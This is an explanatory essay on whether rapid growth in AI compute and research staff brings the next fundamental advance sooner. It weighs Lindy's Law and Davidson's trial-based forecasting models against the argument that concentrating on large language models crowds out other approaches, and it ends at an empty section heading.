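# Whether more compute and more researchers make the next AI breakthrough likelier, and what concentrating them on one approach crowds out

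## What a breakthrough is and how fast the resources behind AI have grown

Artificial intelligence (AI) research depends mainly on skilled people and computing power, and the supply of both has grown very fast since about 2020. Observers disagree about whether this growth brings the next fundamental advance closer. Some argue that it does, whatever form the advance takes, because more people with better equipment are looking for it. Others argue that nearly all of the people, machines and money go to one kind of system, the large language model, leaving too little for the alternatives that might produce a fundamental advance.

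Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems. Researchers measure a single job in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps, and a stock of hardware in operations per second. Because chips differ, the research organisation Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia processor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's specification as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. Research effort is the work of finding new methods, and it is usually measured in researcher-years, though AI systems now do part of the work.

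A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called parameters. Developers train the network to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and at each word the training program shifts the parameters a little to make the right continuation more probable. In further training, people reward the answers they prefer, or a program checks the model's solutions to coding and mathematics problems. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. In a transformer, every word in a passage can draw directly on the others, and the calculations for all the words run at the same time during training, which suits chips built for parallel work.

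Scaling means improving a model by using more compute, data and parameters while keeping the basic method the same. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) explain in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. A model ten times as large trained on ten times as much text therefore needs about a hundred times the compute. Algorithmic progress means improving the methods themselves, which lets developers reach the same result with less compute.

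### What counts as a breakthrough

Most algorithmic progress is steady improvement within one approach, meaning a family of methods that shares its basic assumptions. (Many writers say "paradigm".) A breakthrough opens a new approach or removes a limit of the old one. The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a typical list of the landmarks on the way to today's LLMs:

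- 1950s: neural networks. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts the strength of its connections with experience.
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, in which one layer of units works on the output of another.
- About 2010: modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers on large collections of data.
- 2017: the transformer, and with it the LLM.
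- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's preferences that turned text predictors into usable chatbots.
- 2024: step-by-step reasoning. The model writes out intermediate steps and so spends more compute on a question before it answers.

This list includes only work that led to the LLM. It leaves out, for example, the hand-written rules that dominated the field in the 1970s, when researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements. It also leaves out AlphaZero, a program that Google's laboratory DeepMind built in 2017, which taught itself several board games without human examples and beat the specialised programs at them. An article in the AI publication Transformer (no relation to the network design), *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, says that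 DeepMind's best-known early research was largely on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Someone writing this list in early 2017 might well have ended it with reinforcement learning.

The dates are debatable too. A deep network is essentially many layers of perceptrons, so the 2010 entry marks when an idea from 1967 began to produce results, with far more data and compute. Similarly, Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out one of reinforcement learning's central algorithms in the 1980s, decades before reinforcement learning became a standard stage in training LLMs. In remarks that Transformer quotes, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research now beginning. By his dates, the landmarks of 2022 and 2024 both fall in the age of scaling.

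The number of breakthroughs therefore depends on how large an advance must be to count. If only a change in the basic kind of machine counts, the list shrinks to neural networks and perhaps deep learning, at most two events in about seventy years. If any change in what models can do counts, all six entries qualify, and two of them fall within the last five years. From 1967 on, the gaps between entries are 43, seven, five and two years. The shrinking gaps may reflect acceleration, or equally that small recent advances are easier to remember than small old ones. Any forecast based on these gaps also depends on the threshold chosen.

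Two sensible criteria for a breakthrough give different answers for step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on the organization's index of model capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That is a break in the trend of results, but much less of a break in design, because the underlying network is still a transformer.

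People who expect a new approach also differ on how much of the old one it will replace. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would keep deep learning but drop LLMs as the main approach. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning to need combining with a different kind of method, according to Astral Codex Ten. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. The three could therefore disagree on whether a future discovery was the breakthrough.

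A more radical doubt is whether landmarks matter much to the overall pace of progress. Douglas and Verstyuk assembled long series of AI papers, patents and benchmark results, including an index that combines 8,858 pairings of a task with a dataset. Most of the measures grew exponentially at roughly constant rates. Even the "AI winters", periods around 1974–1980 and 1987–2000 when funding fell and research stalled, do not stand out as exceptions to their model. This is a reason to distrust any history told as a string of turning points, but the evidence has two limits. The broad benchmark data go back less than two decades, so the finding about the winters rests on papers, patents and computer chess. A count of papers also gives the transformer the same weight as any other publication, and cannot show whether the field was moving toward a new approach or refining an old one.

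### How fast the inputs have grown

Compute for the largest training runs has grown fastest. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI's summary of its research gives a range of four- to sixfold a year and lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, as the largest run it knows of, though newer models may well have passed it. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs and projects that this source of growth will end around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense.

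This series measures the size of single, finished runs. It omits the small experiments and abandoned attempts in which researchers try out new methods. A larger run of the same kind is scaling by definition, so fivefold growth in training compute is by itself weak evidence of how much researchers are searching for new methods.

The world's total stock of AI chips, a broader measure, passed 15 million H100-equivalents in data Epoch AI released in January 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By November, total capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, according to the summaries on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The amount of new computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, well below the roughly sixfold rate of 2023.

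Most of that stock is probably never used for frontier research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes this point about the leading laboratories, whose holdings have grown faster than the world's. OpenAI has published the electrical power of its computing fleet, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the last of which is roughly a tenth of the world total. Even a laboratory's total overstates the computing power it uses for research, because the same chips are used to run experiments, train models and answer customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts all three uses together.

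Spending on data centres has reached the scale of a large national budget. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) plan capital expenditure of up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon plans the most, $220 billion, followed by Alphabet with up to $205 billion. The four firms other than SpaceX spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That quarter's spending equalled 84% of their total for 2024, and the $720–740 billion they plan for 2026 is nearly three times that total.

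Capital expenditure is a poor guide to research budgets. It pays for buildings as well as chips; at Google, about 35% of the third quarter's technical investment went into data centres and the rest into servers and networking equipment. Amazon's figure also covers its other businesses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that quarter. Much of the new capacity will serve paying users. A laboratory's own spending on computing is a better guide. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. These sums also combine research with the cost of running products.

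People are harder to count than chips. Douglas and Verstyuk used US employment in computing occupations relevant to AI research, which includes many people who have never worked on AI. Attendance at the main conferences is a narrower measure. Attendance at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 2,429 in 2017 to 10,806 in 2020, when it was held online, and then ranged between about 7,100 and 9,100 a year through 2025. In July 2026 it jumped to 20,456 in person and 2,333 online, according to the ICML (2026) fact sheet, and general registration sold out for the first time. Most of the rise since 2017 therefore came in a single year. Attendance also depends on the location and the size of the hall, and it includes entrepreneurs and students. Neither measure separates out the research staff of the leading laboratories, so the data are weakest for the group with the most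 compute per person.

Paper submissions have grown more steadily. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* lists 1,219 submissions to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) in 2010, 3,240 in 2017 and 15,671 in 2024. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 for 2025, which means submissions grew about 21% a year over fifteen years. ICML received 12,107 submissions in 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*, and 24,661 in 2026.

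A doubling of submissions in twelve months can hardly reflect a doubling of research. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the conference organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI has made the problem worse. Some of the growth may also come from researchers moving in from other fields and venues. NeurIPS mentions newcomers from statistical physics and psychology, and in Douglas and Verstyuk's long-run data the total number of AI papers doubles only about every ten years. Submission counts also exclude research that laboratories choose not to publish.

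The series have faults, but they all show that compute has grown much faster than the number of people using it. The average researcher today has far more compute than the average researcher in 2017, although the amount varies very widely between researchers.

### Relative and absolute crowding out

Growth in these totals does not measure how much of the new effort goes to approaches other than LLMs. Relative crowding out is a fall in the share of resources that goes to these alternatives. Absolute crowding out is a fall in the amount of research done on them. If the whole field grows faster than their share shrinks, only relative crowding out occurs.

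If *R* is the total research effort and *s* is the share that goes to alternatives, the alternatives receive *s* × *R*. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and half of them work on alternatives, which makes 500. If the field grows to 10,000 and 10% work on alternatives, that number doubles to 1,000. If only 3% do, it falls to 300. The question is therefore whether the field grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks.

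Because total resources have grown so fast, alternatives could lose much of their share and still have more papers and compute than before. NeurIPS submissions rose 6.7-fold between 2017 and 2025, so the number on alternatives would have fallen only if their share had dropped below about 15% of its 2017 level, for example from 60% to under 9%. World AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the alternatives' share would have to shrink by more than 60% within a year before they had less compute than before. Both thresholds assume that a paper or a chip contributes as much to the search as it used to. If thin papers inflate the count, or if testing a new idea takes more compute than it did in 2017, useful research on alternatives could decline well before their paper count or compute does.

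## The case that more researchers and more compute bring the next breakthrough sooner

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a short version of this case in 2026. He was answering people who argue that LLMs can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. They reason that AGI therefore needs a new approach and must be too far off to worry about. Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGI and that a new approach is needed, but he disputes the conclusion.

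He first considers how new the approach would have to be. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks because the human brain is a network of neurons, and deep learning seems to him a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. Sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with the transformer. That would make the missing advance about as large as the transformer, which was nine years old in 2026, or at most about as large as deep learning, which was sixteen.

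### Forecasting from the age of an approach

Alexander turns these ages into forecasts using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it already has. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends the rule for conditions of "true ignorance" and gives the example of a geyser that, according to a sign beside it, last erupted 100,000 years ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about the geyser has little reason to expect an eruption that afternoon.

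The rule takes an exact form under one assumption: the present moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the life of the approach, from its invention to the arrival of its successor. The fraction of that life already past is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. For an approach that is *a* years old, a wait of more than *t* further years means that the fraction past is smaller than *a*/(*a* + *t*). Therefore:

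chance of waiting at least *t* more years = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

This chance falls to three quarters when *t* = *a*/3 and to one half when *t* = *a*, so the successor has a 25% chance of arriving within *a*/3 years and a 50% chance within *a* years. *a*/3 is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new approach should give that approach a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years. That is about when people who think LLMs will be enough expect AGI.

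The table applies the formula to his two cases and to two other landmarks on his list.

| Next advance as large as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
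| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Depending on the landmark chosen, the date by which the missing advance has a 25% chance of arriving is anywhere from eight months to twenty years away, so the forecast depends mostly on how large we judge that advance to be. The same rule that gives a transformer-sized advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years also gives it a 25% chance of taking more than 27 years (right-hand column). "As long again" describes only the median wait, because the tail is so long that the average is infinite.

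The forecast date also moves later as time passes, because each year without a successor adds a year to the median wait. In 2009, the year before deep learning arrived by Alexander's dates, the multi-layer perceptron was 42 years old. The formula would then have given even odds of a successor by 2051 and about a 2% chance of one within a year.

### Growing fields and the time between advances

The formula doesn't include researchers or compute, so it gives the same answer for a field of ten people as for a field of a hundred thousand. Alexander discusses the growth of fields separately, in reply to the objection that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each new approach should be harder to find than the last. He answers that fields also add researchers over time, and that the two effects usually cancel, leaving the time between advances roughly constant.

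Growth in research can offset the rising difficulty of breakthroughs. Suppose each breakthrough takes twice as much accumulated research as the one before. A field whose accumulated research doubles every ten years then makes one breakthrough every ten years, for as long as the doubling continues. If the doubling time falls to four years, so does the gap between breakthroughs. AI papers double about every ten years in Douglas and Verstyuk's long series, while submissions to NeurIPS have recently doubled in just under four, so the predicted gap depends heavily on the choice of measure. The factor of two is also arbitrary. If each breakthrough took ten times as much research as the last, the gaps would be more than three times as long.

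Alexander gives no data for the cancellation, and the gaps in his own list are far from constant, lengthening up to 2010 and shrinking after it. He gives two reasons why AI should do better than other fields. The number of AI researchers has grown at what he calls an unprecedented pace for a science, and he expects growth to speed up again once AI systems do research themselves. He therefore treats the nine- and sixteen-year waits as upper bounds.

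Alexander's argument about compute concerns what happens after a discovery. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. The leading laboratories already have the machines. If someone found a new approach in 2030, a laboratory willing to commit to it could quickly train very large models with it. Alexander also expects laboratories to turn to new approaches within months if scaling ever stalls. All of this would shorten the time between a discovery and its use, but it would not make the discovery itself happen sooner.

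### Research as a series of trials

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), presents a model in which growth in researchers and compute brings the discovery closer. Tom Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who knows only what resources have gone into it each year and that AGI has not arrived. He asks how likely this person should think AGI is in the coming years. The same reasoning works for any goal that a field pursues without knowing how far away it is.

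In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success. Before the first trial, the observer's average estimate of *p* is 1/*m*, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability. Each failure then makes low values of *p* more likely.

The update takes two steps. Davidson's usual setting gives each possible value of *p* an initial weight proportional to (1 − *p*)^(*m* − 2), which has the average 1/*m*. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Multiplying the two gives (1 − *p*)^(*m* + *n* − 2), which is the original expression with *m* + *n* in place of *m*. Therefore:

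chance that the next trial succeeds, after *n* failures = 1 / (*m* + *n*)

Davidson's central guess for the first trial is 1 in 300. From the end of 1956 to the end of 2020 there were 64 failed years, which leaves a chance of 1 in 364 for 2021. If 2021 fails, the chance for 2022 is 1 in 365, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

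because every number between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

If the yearly chance of building AGI started at 1 in 300, sixty-four years of failure lower it only to 1 in 364. Someone who expected a long search from the start learns little from its length. Davidson infers that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. To put the chance of AGI by 2036 near 1%, a person would need to have believed in 1956 that the work would probably take many centuries.

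The same cancellation works for any numbers. After *n* failures, the chance that the next *t* trials all fail is (*n* + *m* − 1)/(*n* + *m* − 1 + *t*). With *m* = 1 this becomes *n*/(*n* + *t*), which is Alexander's formula. Lindy's Law is therefore Davidson's rule with no initial doubt, and adding even a little doubt makes the forecast dates later. Suppose an observer in 2017 gave a successor to the transformer a one in ten chance of appearing in its first year. After nine years without one, the chance of a successor reaches 25% in six more years, compared with three under Lindy's Law, and 50% in eighteen, compared with nine.

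### Counting researchers and compute as trials

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more research happened in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's second version counts a trial each time the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI rises by 1%. If that total grows at a rate *g*, the number of trials in a year is

ln(1 + *g*) / ln(1.01).

Growth of 5% a year gives about 5 trials a year, and growth of 20% gives about 18. A field of 1,000 people has as many trials each year as a field of 100,000 if both grow at 5%. In this version of the case, a field of any size has to keep growing to maintain its number of trials a year. If a field that had long grown at 20% froze its staff, it would go from 18 trials a year to about 17 in the first year and about 6 in the eleventh, because each year's work would add a smaller percentage to a growing total.

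Davidson derives the percentage rule from a model economists use for research in general. If *A* is the level of technology and *L* the number of researchers, *A* grows at the rate δ*L**A*^φ, where δ is a constant and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new work. Measurements of falling returns to research suggest that φ is below 1. If so, *A* is proportional to the accumulated researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ), and each 1% increase in accumulated research improves technology by a fixed percentage. With φ at one half, that percentage is about 2%. Davidson then assumes that each such improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

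Davidson rejected a simpler rule in which every researcher-year is a trial. Under that rule, a field a hundred times larger would have a hundred times as many chances. But with the number of researchers growing exponentially, the rule puts nearly all of the probability in a period of about twenty years, and after a thousand years of failure it would still give the next year as good a chance as ever. He found both results unreasonable for someone who has little idea how hard the problem is.

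To compare AI with other fields, he took 4.3% a year, the average growth in the number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014, as normal. A field growing at that rate gets one trial, or chance of success, per calendar year. His sources for AI gave growth rates from 3% to 21%, and he preferred 11%, which came from a count of peer-reviewed papers. At 11%, each calendar year counts as about two and a half trials, which makes about 159 failed trials up to 2020 and 40 more trials between then and 2036. The chance of success by 2036 is therefore 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the figure for calendar years.

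Faster growth raises the forecast less than one might expect, because it also adds to the count of past failures. At 21% a year, almost five times the normal rate, the forecast reaches only 11%. Acceleration has a stronger effect, and the same formula would give about 14% if growth had been 11% until 2020 and then risen to 21%. Alexander's point that growth is entering a faster regime therefore matters more to the case than the large number of people already in the field.

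Davidson's third version counts a trial for every 1% rise in the largest amount of compute used to develop a single AI system. He based his conversion between compute and research on an OpenAI study of image recognition. Better methods had cut the compute needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years, or five and a half doublings in efficiency, while by his estimate total researcher-years had doubled about once. His shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* therefore treats a 20% rise in compute as equivalent to one ordinary year of research. The table gives the chances of AGI by 2036 in all three versions. The cautious and bold columns vary the first-trial chance and, where it matters, the growth of researchers or compute.

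| What counts as a trial | Cautious inputs | Central inputs | Bold inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A rise in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A rise in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central figure for compute is high partly because of a separate assumption. Davidson gave half the weight to the search having begun in earnest only around 2000 or later, when computers comparable to the brain first became affordable, and this excludes most of the past failures. He averaged many versions of the calculation, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

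These figures are now dated. They stop at 2020 and deliberately exclude everything known about what AI systems can do. The compute assumptions have dated fastest. Davidson's moderate scenario had spending on the largest training run rise from $4.6 million to $1 billion by 2036 while computation became a hundred times cheaper, which would let compute grow about 20,000-fold. Grok 4, released in 2025, used more than 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, the largest run in his data. Measured in orders of magnitude, about three quarters of the growth he allowed for sixteen years happened in five. The mechanism still holds, in that fast growth in an input squeezes many trials into a short period.

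### Affordable experiments at the scale of a human lifetime

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, bases his version of the case on what experimenters can afford. By his rough estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime. When he wrote, that much computation cost about $200,000, and he expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. By Davidson's figures, training GPT-3 in 2020 took about as much computation and cost $4.6 million. A group with a modest grant can now give an untested method as much compute as the world's largest training run had in 2020.

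Greenblatt argues that AGI might come around when researchers can run many experiments that each use about as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime, as well as some much larger training runs. Researchers can now do both. Over the next decade, compute will also grow by many more orders of magnitude, and some of it will go to methods other than LLMs. A method that fails at one scale may work at another that nobody has tried yet. Greenblatt does not think these reasons alone should raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. If progress with LLMs fizzled out, he would put it at around 20%.

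An opponent in the same exchange asked why one human lifetime should be the relevant amount of compute, when evolution also had to produce the brain. Davidson's report puts a lifetime at about 10^24 FLOP and all of evolution at about 10^41. If the true requirement is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between the two, each tenfold increase in compute within that range has about a 6% chance of reaching it. At the recent fivefold growth per year, that comes to roughly 4% a year for as long as the growth lasts. Greenblatt replied that evolution was extremely wasteful and deserves less weight. His opponent pointed out that evolution also had far more data than one person gets in a lifetime.

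The 4% figure is based on the compute used in the largest training runs, nearly all of which train LLMs. A larger LLM tests whether LLMs work at a larger scale, and it tests other methods only by accident. Greenblatt's argument is sounder where it relies on the falling price of a lifetime-sized experiment, because cheaper experiments help anyone with an unusual idea and a small budget.

### How much rests on the starting guess

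Davidson himself warns against assuming that something that has lasted X years will last X more. His example is a month-old building, which nobody expects to come down after another month because buildings usually stand for decades. Age is a good guide to how much longer something will last only when there is no better evidence, or when it has already lasted much longer than anyone expected. Otherwise, Lindy's Law makes the remaining wait look too short. Alexander calls his waits upper bounds because AI research is growing, but Davidson's objection suggests they could be too short, and neither author measures which effect is larger.

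People know roughly how often new approaches to AI have come along, and many have views on what the present one lacks. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader named continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience after release, as the main missing piece, and thought that no amount of further training could add it to a system that starts out by imitating text. Another considered it more a problem of cost and practicality than a technical limit. Whoever is right, a forecaster who can name the missing piece and judge how close people are to it has better evidence about when the next breakthrough will come than the age of the transformer.

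Davidson's model makes room for such knowledge in the first-trial chance, but he had to guess it. A first-trial chance of 1 in 50 gives 12% by 2036, counting calendar years, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. He settled on 1 in 300 after looking at four groups of comparable cases:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. Davidson lists eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years. His conservative reading, which tries to correct for the missing failures, gives 1 in 300, and his optimistic reading gives 1 in 50.
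- Technologies that transformed work and society. He counts two in all of history, behind the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and derives a ceiling of 1 in 130.
- Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. Applying the model to all of them should not produce a crowd of revolutions every decade, which suggests a ceiling of about 1 in 100.
- Notable mathematical conjectures. In the historical record, an open conjecture had about 1 chance in 170 of falling in any given year.

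Davidson gives the most weight to the ambitious technologies and the least to the conjectures. For a breakthrough in method, which may depend on a single insight, the conjectures could be the better comparison. But all four groups measure how long it takes to reach one particular goal, whereas a breakthrough can take many forms, and the chance that at least one of them arrives must be higher than the chance of any one alone. So a first-trial chance of 1 in 300 is probably much too low for the next advance as large as the transformer, though no one has worked out a better figure as carefully.

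Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, also notes that the results depend heavily on the first-trial chance and the subjective choice of comparisons behind it. Davidson agrees, and says that other authors would have arrived at different numbers, but argues that forecasters who avoid guessing this chance end up making a worse guess. The standard way to express complete ignorance, a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts from an even chance on the first trial. Applied to AI in 1956, it would have implied a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure would have been 99% if a trial lasted a month instead of a year. The unit of time hardly matters when the first-trial chance is based on real cases, because a forecaster who switches from years to months picks a smaller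 chance to match.

A track record would do more to settle the matter. One of Alexander's readers complained that people who forecast AGI seldom compare their arguments with the many technological predictions that failed. Davidson lists a similar exercise as future work, in which he would collect what people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and check how well his method would have forecast it.

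### Steps in sequence and duplicated attempts

The model also assumes that each trial has the same chance of success regardless of how the others turned out, but real research builds on earlier results. Nobody could have invented the transformer in 1957. One academic reviewer of Davidson's report objected that if AGI takes several breakthroughs in a row, each one changes the odds of the next.

Davidson replies that a forecaster can start counting later, once the groundwork is in place, or build the steps into the model. He tried versions in which AGI needs several separate achievements, in any order or in a fixed one. In these versions, success is nearly impossible in the early years and more likely later. When he gave every version the same chance of success within the first hundred years, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other after 35 to 50 years. The forecast for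 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

His third, more general reply is that the forecast depends mainly on how hard the problem looked at the start, how much one learns from failure, and how fast the inputs grow. He argues that changing the shape of the curve while keeping those three fixed would move the result by less than a factor of two. He calls this argument inconclusive because he tried only a few alternatives.

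The replies work only for a forecaster who has no idea how many pieces are missing and so must allow that there may be just one. By Davidson's own figures, if every piece had started with an even chance of success in its first year and had then resisted 64 years of work, one missing piece would leave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, two independent pieces would leave 4%, and three would leave 0.8%. Hassabis's "one or two big ideas" therefore covers a fivefold difference in the chance of AGI by that date. Davidson calls full independence an aggressive assumption, because a forecaster who accepts it cannot treat many solved pieces as evidence that the last few will probably be easy too.

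None of this accounts for researchers who copy one another. Suppose that 100 teams each test a different idea, and that each idea has a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 63%. If the teams form ten groups and each group tests a different idea, the chance drops to just under 10%. If all 100 teams test the same idea, it is 1%. Real research lies somewhere in between, because a second attempt at an idea can differ in skill and detail, and may succeed where the first failed. But the number of researchers and the amount of compute don't measure how many different ideas are being tested.

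The forecasts already allow for some copying among researchers. Davidson's first-trial chance is based on real fields, where people also followed fashions and repeated each other's work. In Lindy's Law, a constant amount of copying cancels out because it reduces past failures and future trials in the same proportion. Copying makes the forecasts too high only if it becomes more common than it used to be. At 11% growth, Davidson's model has 40 trials between 2021 and 2036. If half of them repeated the others, the chance of success would fall from 8% to about 4%, the same as the model's figure for a field growing at the ordinary rate.

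## The case that concentrating on one approach crowds out the search for others

People who think the boom has slowed the search for a breakthrough complain mainly that researchers copy one another. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, while he worked at Google. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI, probably by five to ten years. He said OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research and had started a wave of excitement about LLMs that "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He also said the field had moved faster in 2015 or 2016, with about a thousandth as many people, because they explored more directions.

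Chollet calls LLMs an off-ramp because he distinguishes skill from intelligence. Skill is being good at particular tasks, and intelligence is the ability to pick up a new skill quickly from very little data. In his view, an LLM stores an enormous number of patterns and small solution programs and retrieves the one that fits, so a larger model stores more of them and becomes more skilful without becoming more intelligent.

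He did not explain how he arrived at five to ten years. He said laboratories still shared everything in 2020, four years before he spoke, so even a complete standstill from then on would have caused only four years of delay. At least part of the delay he estimated must therefore come from later years, when he expected the concentration on LLMs to continue.

Yann LeCun has made a similar complaint since he left Meta in November 2025. In a New York Times interview, quoted in the blog post *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026), he described a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley that leaves little room for approaches with more long-term promise. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he later compared LLM research to "a trench that everybody is digging", with each laboratory afraid of falling behind if it works on something else. He accepts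 that LLMs are useful, but thinks their fluency misleads people. In April 2026 he told an audience that they "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

LeCun says LLMs cannot plan, because they do not predict the results of their actions, and that their mistakes accumulate over long tasks. If a system gets each step wrong with probability *e* and never corrects itself, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate, it would complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. This is much less of a problem for a system that checks its work and goes back to fix mistakes, as newer reasoning models often do.

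Ilya Sutskever makes a milder version of this argument. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that scaling had crowded out other ideas until "everyone started to do the same thing", and that AI now had more companies than ideas. But he doesn't regard scaling as a mistake, because it worked. Companies liked it because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, whereas money spent on open-ended research may produce nothing. He expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything, so he thinks researchers will go back to trying many things. On this account, the crowding out happened mainly from 2020 to 2025.

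All three men have a stake in the argument. Chollet was launching a million-dollar prize for a test he had designed to require new ideas. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to LLMs, according to Transformer, and Sutskever's company, SSI, has raised $3 billion. The fundraising also shows that investors will back a different approach, at least when a famous researcher proposes it.

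### What the AAAI survey measured

Critics of scaling often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. TechSpot reported that one contributor, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling seemed misplaced.

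The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked at universities and 19% at companies. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% may therefore describe a self-selected part of the sample, and it gives little weight to staff at the companies doing the scaling. Academics know the alternatives better than most, but many work on one and may favor it.

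A more basic problem is that the question was only about scaling. Fortune (2025) reported the result beside LeCun's remark that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, and many people inside the leading laboratories could agree with that. Someone who expects an LLM team to discover one more idea as significant as step-by-step reasoning, and add it to an LLM, belongs with the 76%. The survey is good evidence that researchers thought something was missing in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that they thought the field was looking for it in the wrong place.

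### How well "off-ramp" has held up

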